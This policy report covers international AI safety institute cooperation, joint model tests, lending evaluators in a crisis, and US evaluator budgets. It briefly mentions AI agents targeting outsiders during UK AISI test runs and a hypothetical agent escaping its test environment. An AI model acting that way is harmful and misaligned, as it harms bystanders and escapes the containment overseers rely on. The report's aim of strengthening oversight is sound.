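The United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

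The network's main purpose is to improve evaluations and make their results easier to compare. It also has a political side, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" as one of CAISI's reasons for taking part.

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint tests. In the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B the same public tests. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore measured a score of 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The teams compared code and logs, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software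 read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the Americans put more work into their prompts and measured a score of 82.7, compared with Britain's 73.3.

Singapore led the second test, in February 2025. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open models in ten languages while its partners helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and checked the answers. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. Few national teams have someone who can judge whether an answer in Telugu or Kiswahili is dangerous, so allies can provide help that extra staff at home might not.

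The third test, published in July 2025, was the largest and covered AI agents. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, and institutes from countries including Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped read the logs. According to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, the log readers found that agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those failures may therefore be poor evidence of the agents' skill. A government could also reasonably ask allies to help read logs after a capability jump.

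None of these tests was a response to an emergency, and the first took weeks even though it used simple public benchmarks. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second test, nor in the third, as reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The week-long assessment of Kimi K3 is better evidence that joint testing can be fast, but only the American and British institutes took part.

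### Does any agreement cover a crisis?

The United States and Britain signed a memorandum on AI safety in April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their AI safety institutes would "explore personnel exchanges", run at least one joint test and share information as far as laws and contracts allowed. The summary mentions no duty to lend staff in an emergency, though the full memorandum could include one.

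The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 went slightly further. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* lists "exchanging talent between the Institutes" among the deal's aims, without the word "explore". But the deal is not legally binding, commits no money, and takes effect only as the two countries make progress on a separate trade agreement.

That condition caused trouble in December 2025, when the United States suspended the deal because officials were frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods, among other things, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). Talks resumed early in 2026. In October, *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) described the revival as partial, with disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules still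 unresolved. The two institutes published their Kimi K3 assessment during this period, so they don't need the deal to work together. Even so, a promise to lend evaluators should not depend on the outcome of trade disputes.

Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentions "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". It also provides for sharing sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. That could save time in an emergency because the secure channels already exist. But exploring staff exchanges does not guarantee that either government will have a named evaluator ready to send.

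### Four ways to lend help

An ally can send evaluators, let them work remotely on the host's systems, take over some of the tests, or share its findings. The table lists what the two governments may need to agree on for each option.

| Form of help | Clearances | Company's consent | Liability | Pay | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People travel | Host accepts the lender's clearances or keeps guests on unclassified work | Foreign officials may use the model | Host covers mistakes made under its direction | Lender pays salaries; host pays travel | Host owns the report; guests know what they may tell their own government |
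| Remote work | The same, with a secure link for classified work | Access from another country | Who stops a dangerous run, and who pays for any harm | Lender pays salaries; host pays for computing | Host owns the report; rules on copying logs |
| Split tests | Each country clears its own staff | Same model version for every institute | Each institute answers for its own tests | Each pays its own costs | Joint report, with a rule for disagreements |
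| Results only | Readers are cleared for what they receive | Named allies may see confidential findings | Who answers for a leak | No payment | Lender owns them; limits on passing them on |

Sending people makes the most sense for rare specialists, such as a biologist who also knows AI. But the host government's restrictions on foreigners could keep them from doing their work. In June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which would presumably have prevented a British evaluator on loan in Washington from testing it. An agreement to lend evaluators therefore needs to exempt them from such orders.

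Evaluators who work remotely don't need to travel or get a visa, but liability is harder to assign. In July, AI agents targeted outsiders during UK AISI runs. If a Canadian evaluator in Ottawa had started those runs, each government might have expected the other to deal with the people affected. The host government should at least have the power to stop any run immediately, whoever started it.

Splitting the tests is probably the best choice for two institutes that both have the model. Neither has to train newcomers, and each can use its own computers and secure rooms. They would need to agree on the model version, prompts and token limits first, or they might repeat the confusion over Llama's maths scores. According to AISI's summary, France's institute has published advice that evaluators with limited time should identify the decision the results will inform, then begin with light tests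 to see where deeper ones are worthwhile. Allies could each run light tests in a different field on the first day, then all move to the field with the most worrying results.

The partners would also have to decide who can publish. In June, the US government told CAISSI to stop publishing. If CAISSI and UK AISI split the tests of an American model, the US might want to withhold a joint report that the UK wanted to release. They could agree that each government may publish its own part after giving the other a few days to remove dangerous details.

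Sharing results needs the fewest people and could happen within hours, but the recipient has to trust tests it did not run. Sharing may also need the developer's permission, since the 2024 memorandum makes it subject to contracts. UK AISI could ask each company now for a clause that lets it brief named allies in confidence. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods and withhold only sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons. An ally that received the methods, the logs and the model version could at least check the tests for mistakes.

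### How mutual aid works elsewhere

The Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC) lets US states borrow people and equipment from each other in disasters. After Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, states used it to send about 66,000 people to the Gulf Coast, roughly 46,500 of them from the National Guard. The number of Guard members there peaked about ten days after Katrina struck.

EMAC can work that fast because the states settled the terms in law beforehand. A state can make a request by phone and confirm it in writing within 30 days. The borrowing state reimburses the lender and treats the visitors as its own agents if someone sues, while the lender covers their injuries. States also recognise each other's professional licences, much as allies would have to recognise each other's security clearances. A lender may withhold whatever resources it needs to protect itself. Allied governments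 could adapt nearly all of these terms, but they would have to add the developer's consent, which has no equivalent in disaster aid.

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which WHO coordinates, lends experts across borders. It has sent more than 3,000 people to outbreaks since 2000. Their home institutions usually keep paying their salaries while WHO covers travel and living costs, an arrangement that would suit AI institutes too.

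The network has also had to wait for access. During the SARS epidemic, a WHO team arrived in Beijing on 23 March 2003 but did not reach Guangdong, the province where the disease had first appeared, until 3 April. The Chinese government had not let the team travel, so it spent eleven days without the evidence it needed. Borrowed AI evaluators could face a similar delay while officials negotiated access with a company.

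The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams are the closest existing example of how allied governments might lend each other AI evaluators. Lithuania leads a group of countries that pool experts into a team of about eight to twelve people, which can help a member or partner respond to a cyberattack. The countries activated the team for Ukraine on 22 February 2022, but Russia invaded two days later and the team did not deploy there as planned. Teams have since helped Moldova, but there have been too few missions to judge how well they perform.

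A team of eight to twelve would be a large addition to CAISSI. If each of the nine other network members lent two evaluators, CAISSI would gain 18 people. But two people may be a big share of a small institute's experts.

### Who gets the model?

Lending evaluators would not have solved the main problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which was access to the model. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, The Star reported. Australia, Canada and Japan all had institutes, but they had to rely on what Britain published or told them privately. Their evaluators could have joined the testing in London, but Anthropic would presumably have had to agree.

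Unequal access to the model could make some evaluators easier to borrow. An institute without access has less to do after a jump, so its government loses little by lending staff and gains people with direct experience of the model. Britain has more experienced evaluators than most allies but is likely to need them for its own tests.

Even Britain, one of America's closest partners in AI testing, depends on Washington for access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI before release. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason, "because they're American companies".

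The administration reversed the decision within weeks, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). But Kelly reported that the September refusal was Anthropic's second in a month, so the White House's request may not have been the only obstacle. A future lending agreement would be much more useful if the US government promised not to block access for the allies that signed it.

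Allies have some leverage of their own. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although it belongs to an American company. The AI Act lets the EU demand access to models on its market, but that may not help with a model its developer does not release to the public.

### When everyone needs help at once

Allied governments may have no evaluators to spare after a capability jump, because it could worry all of them on the same day, whereas a hurricane usually leaves most US states with people to lend. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, in late February 2020, Italy asked other EU countries for masks, and at first none offered any through the EU's emergency system. Romania and Norway sent doctors and nurses to northern Italy in April. Governments may likewise become more willing to lend evaluators once they understand their own risks, but by then the borrower would have missed the first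 days of testing.

Allies could reduce this problem by agreeing who will cover which field. If Britain led on hacking and Canada on another field, each could keep its staff at home and still get the other's results. The arrangement would fail if the Canadians had no access to the models, so the AI companies would have to be part of it from the start.

A government might also decide not to ask for help. Borrowing evaluators reveals that something has happened, and officials may see a new AI capability as an advantage over other countries, especially if it helps their own hackers. IFP argues that a larger American lead would give the United States more leverage in talks about AI risks. It does not suggest hiding a jump from allies, but an official who sees the lead as leverage may hesitate to invite foreign evaluators. Secrecy would probably limit lending to the Five Eyes, or rule it out, in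 the cases where outside experts could be most useful.

### The US and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details.

IFP wants the two countries to use the dialogue to develop common guidelines for managing the risks of very fast AI progress and to discuss how each could verify what the other is doing. It also recommends that the international network cooperate with China's institute, which is not a member. CAISI's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence will make that awkward.

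A channel for reporting incidents lets one government warn another, but the recipient can't check the warning without testing the model. There is no public sign that the United States or China would let the other's officials test a model it keeps private. The United States can already test many Chinese models without permission, but China can't do the same with the best American ones.

A warning could still help evaluators decide what to test. If China reported that one of its agents had escaped from a test environment, and explained how, CAISI could try the same scenario on American models that week. It could do this without borrowing anyone from Beijing, but it would need enough detail to reproduce the incident, and China might regard that detail as secret.

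## Should governments build surge capacity or larger permanent teams?

A government could hire more permanent evaluators instead of relying on reserves, retainers and borrowed staff. Most groups that have studied the question want both, and they differ mainly in which they would fund first.

### The case for surge capacity

The Institute for Law & AI argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at market salaries would cost too much, and that federal pay ceilings would probably prevent it anyway. It also thinks the government is unlikely to hire them soon, because the administration has been shrinking the federal workforce.

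The pay ceilings are a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Two hundred people at $500,000 each, roughly the median for software engineers in the AI industry, would cost $100 million a year. That is ten times CAISI's regular budget, but not much more than the price of one F-35 fighter jet, which IFP puts at about $84 million. The federal government could find the money, but it could not easily pay anyone $500,000 because its ordinary salaries are capped at less than half that.

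The institute also points out that the people with the newest knowledge mostly work outside government. This is true of building frontier models, but less so of testing them. UK AISI tests models from several companies, while an engineer at OpenAI would rarely see an unreleased Anthropic model. A permanent evaluator may therefore be better than a company engineer at judging whether a new model is a real jump in capability.

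Reserves are more flexible than permanent teams, and supporters of permanent teams find this argument harder to answer. A reserve can include a virologist or a chip-security expert whom the government needs for one week a year, while a permanent team would have to pay that person all year or do without. But the argument applies mostly to rare specialists, and every assessment needs people who can run tests and read logs.

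### The case for permanent teams

IFP and the Federation of American Scientists both want a much larger CAISI. The Federation argues that occasional consultations with industry can't replace sustained, independent assessment. IFP calls temporary assignments and loans from other agencies "piecemeal solutions" that would not be enough for even a small version of the centre. Neither was writing about a trained reserve; IFP was looking for ways to cover a budget gap. Their criticism is a good reason not to use borrowed staff for everyday work, but it isn't an argument against using them in an emergency.

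Much of the everyday work has to be done before a jump. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews an OpenAI blueprint for a federal framework, warns that the blueprint's main requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that don't exist yet. A reservist who comes for ten days can run an existing test but will rarely have time to develop a new one.

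Outside experts also need permanent staff to supervise them, so a reserve would be of little use on its own. A permanent team could still test a model without a reserve, though more slowly or less thoroughly. This is a reason to build the team first, at least until it is large enough to supervise newcomers.

The Institute for Law & AI accepts that permanent capacity is important. Salvador and colleagues propose both a part-time reserve and $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISSI. IFP also sets aside part of its proposed budget for outside specialists, so that CAISSI doesn't need every skill in-house.

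### What the proposed budgets would buy

| Plan | Cost a year | Staff | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI in fiscal 2026 | $10 million, or about $15 million with its loan | 20 to 30 | A few rapid evaluations, guidance and work with companies |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 34 more positions | Faster tests of frontier models; more evaluations of Chinese models |
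| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million | About 57, by IFP's cost ratios | Core tests of new models for the most serious risks; basic standards |
| IFP's "equipped" version | Up to $84 million | 184 | Every task in the administration's AI plan; wider and more frequent tests |
| Federation of American Scientists' "CAISI+" | $67 million to $155 million, after $155 million to $275 million for setup | 80 to 150 technical staff | Advanced tests, research, emergency warnings and a highly secure computing centre |

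IFP starts with about $350,000 a person, or $64 million for 184 people. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. The contracts and grants budget, about $7 million a year, could pay for outside expertise. The retainer in the earlier example, with ten evaluators on call, would use about 3% of it.

The $5.7 million for computing looks less generous, because in the earlier estimate one large set of hacking tests with a higher token limit could cost up to $12.8 million. IFP also assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so CAISSI could later move the engineers who built them to other work. Britain's cyber ranges have become too easy far sooner than that, so CAISSI would probably have to keep those engineers building tests and might need more than $84 million. In a later report, IFP calls that figure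 a minimum because responding to AI systems that automate AI research would require substantially more.

CAISI+ would cost roughly $0.8 million to $1 million a year for each technical employee, about twice IFP's cost per person. The comparison is loose because the Federation of American Scientists leaves support staff out of the headcount. CAISI+ would have more influence in an emergency because its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call urgent meetings of senior national security officials. The plan dates from mid-2025 and aimed for full capacity by early 2027, a target CAISI will not meet.

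The larger budget IFP proposes is more than eight times CAISI's regular budget, and CAISI+ would cost about 7 to 15 times that regular budget to run. Either would put United States spending roughly level with Britain's or ahead of it in dollars. IFP estimates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

Congress could appropriate more money. The administration could also move funds within NIST, where about 70% of a $1.1 billion research account is flexible, or use a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. IFP suggests the fund could also pay for surge capacity.

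### 100 reservists or 100 permanent staff?

Suppose the government can have either 100 reservists who train for ten days a year or 100 permanent evaluators. Members of both groups earn the 2025 federal base rate of about $163,000 a year, or $625 a day. The table uses IFP's multiplier of 1.8 to turn salaries into full employment costs. The size of the reserve office and the cost of exercises are guesses.

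| First-year cost | 100 reservists | 100 permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0.6 million | $16.3 million |
| Benefits, offices and other overheads | Included in the lines below | $13.0 million |
| Top Secret clearances at $5,000 each | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Six people to run the programme | $1.8 million | None |
| Two exercises | $0.5 million | None |
| Total | $3.4 million | $29.8 million |

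The permanent team costs 26 times as much as the reserve in pay, but about nine times as much in total, because a reserve needs an office, clearances and exercises no matter how little its members work. If a fifth of the reservists left each year, the reserve would cost about $3 million in later years.

In a year without a crisis, the reserve provides 1,000 days of expert time, about as much as four or five full-time employees. If the reservists spend those days on exercises, the government gets little more than a tested list of people who know its systems. If they help with real evaluations, it also gets some results. The permanent team provides about 22,000 days after leave and holidays, roughly as many as UK AISI's technical staff.

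A day of a reservist's time costs about $3,400, compared with $1,350 for a permanent evaluator, so the reserve saves money only if the government rarely needs its members.

In a crisis, nearly all the permanent staff could start the same day, unless they were busy with an urgent assessment of another model. At the response rates in the earlier reserve example, 25 to 50 of the reservists would turn up within two weeks. Ten days' work from 50 of them would cost another $0.3 million.

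Both options could be hard to staff. A reserve of 100 would need most of the 164 eligible people in the earlier example. A permanent team could also hire people willing to leave an AI company and sell their shares, but a salary of $163,000 may not persuade many of them. At IFP's assumed salary of $195,200, the permanent team would cost about $35 million before clearances.

### Government evaluators inside companies

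If government evaluators already worked inside the AI companies, officials could hear about a capability jump the same day, from people with access to the model. METR has staff inside Anthropic, but they don't work for a government.

The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would put federal evaluators inside American AI companies. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text.

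*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill as a discussion draft as of 4 December. The evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would leave the checking to independent organisations.

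Covering internal use is valuable, because a company may use a powerful model itself well before it sells it. The 18-month delay before most of the measures start is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain the power to order emergency halts, but if Congress passed the law in June 2027, most of it would not take effect until December 2028.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper, proposes a similar arrangement in which federal examiners would have full access to companies' models and facilities. It cites the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories, as examples to follow. IFP likewise wants CAISSI to "forward deploy" staff so that the government learns about companies' research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk.

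Placing government evaluators inside AI companies would still require the government to hire. Six evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord would make 36 people, more than CAISI's entire staff. At $350,000 each, they would cost $12.6 million a year, which exceeds CAISI's regular budget. CAISI would also still need a central team to test Chinese models, since Z.ai and Moonshot AI are unlikely to let American officials work inside their companies.

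Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for years may also come to see its risks as the company does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits its resident inspectors to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators would probably need to move sooner, but each time one left, the government would lose someone who knew the company's models and people.

### If jumps are rare, frequent or very fast

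If a jump happens once every three years, a reserve looks like good value, because it would cost about $9 million over that time, compared with roughly $88 million for the permanent team in the example. The government would still need a small core of evaluators to keep the tests current. Otherwise, by the time the reservists were called up, the tests would be so outdated that every new model would pass them.

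Jumps have come more often than that lately. In hacking, there were arguably two in 2026, one with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring and another with GPT-6 Astra in the autumn. At that rate, a reservist who worked ten days on each jump would serve 30 days a year, including ten of training, which many employers might tolerate. If jumps came every month, the same reservist would reach the 130-day limit for special government employees, and most employers would object long before then. The permanent staff would also spend all year supervising newcomers, so the government would do better to hire more permanent evaluators.

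A single jump can also be too fast for a reserve. If thieves stole a dangerous model and put it online, officials might have to act within hours. Reservists who started on the second day could help with later decisions, but officials would have to rely on people already at work for the first decisions.

IFP considers a more extreme possibility, in which AI systems take over AI research and jumps as large as Mythos come every week or even every day. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted that this research will be fully automated by 2028, and a simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. It is less clear how much faster models would then improve. Anthropic's tests show a quicker trend since Mythos, but IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no speed-up as of August 2026. Full automation might also only sustain the current rate of progress.

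If jumps did come weekly, a government that spent the EU's 20 business days on each would always have about four assessments under way. Even a team of 184 would struggle with that. It would have to run automated tests continuously, ideally from inside the companies, and save its experts for the most worrying results.

The government might also try to slow the jumps down. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISSI make companies set and follow limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. IFP wants CAISSI to work out thresholds in advance at which a company could move researchers and computers from the riskiest work to safety and defence. To enforce either, CAISSI would need evaluators who measured the companies' models continuously, which a reserve that trained ten days a year could not do.
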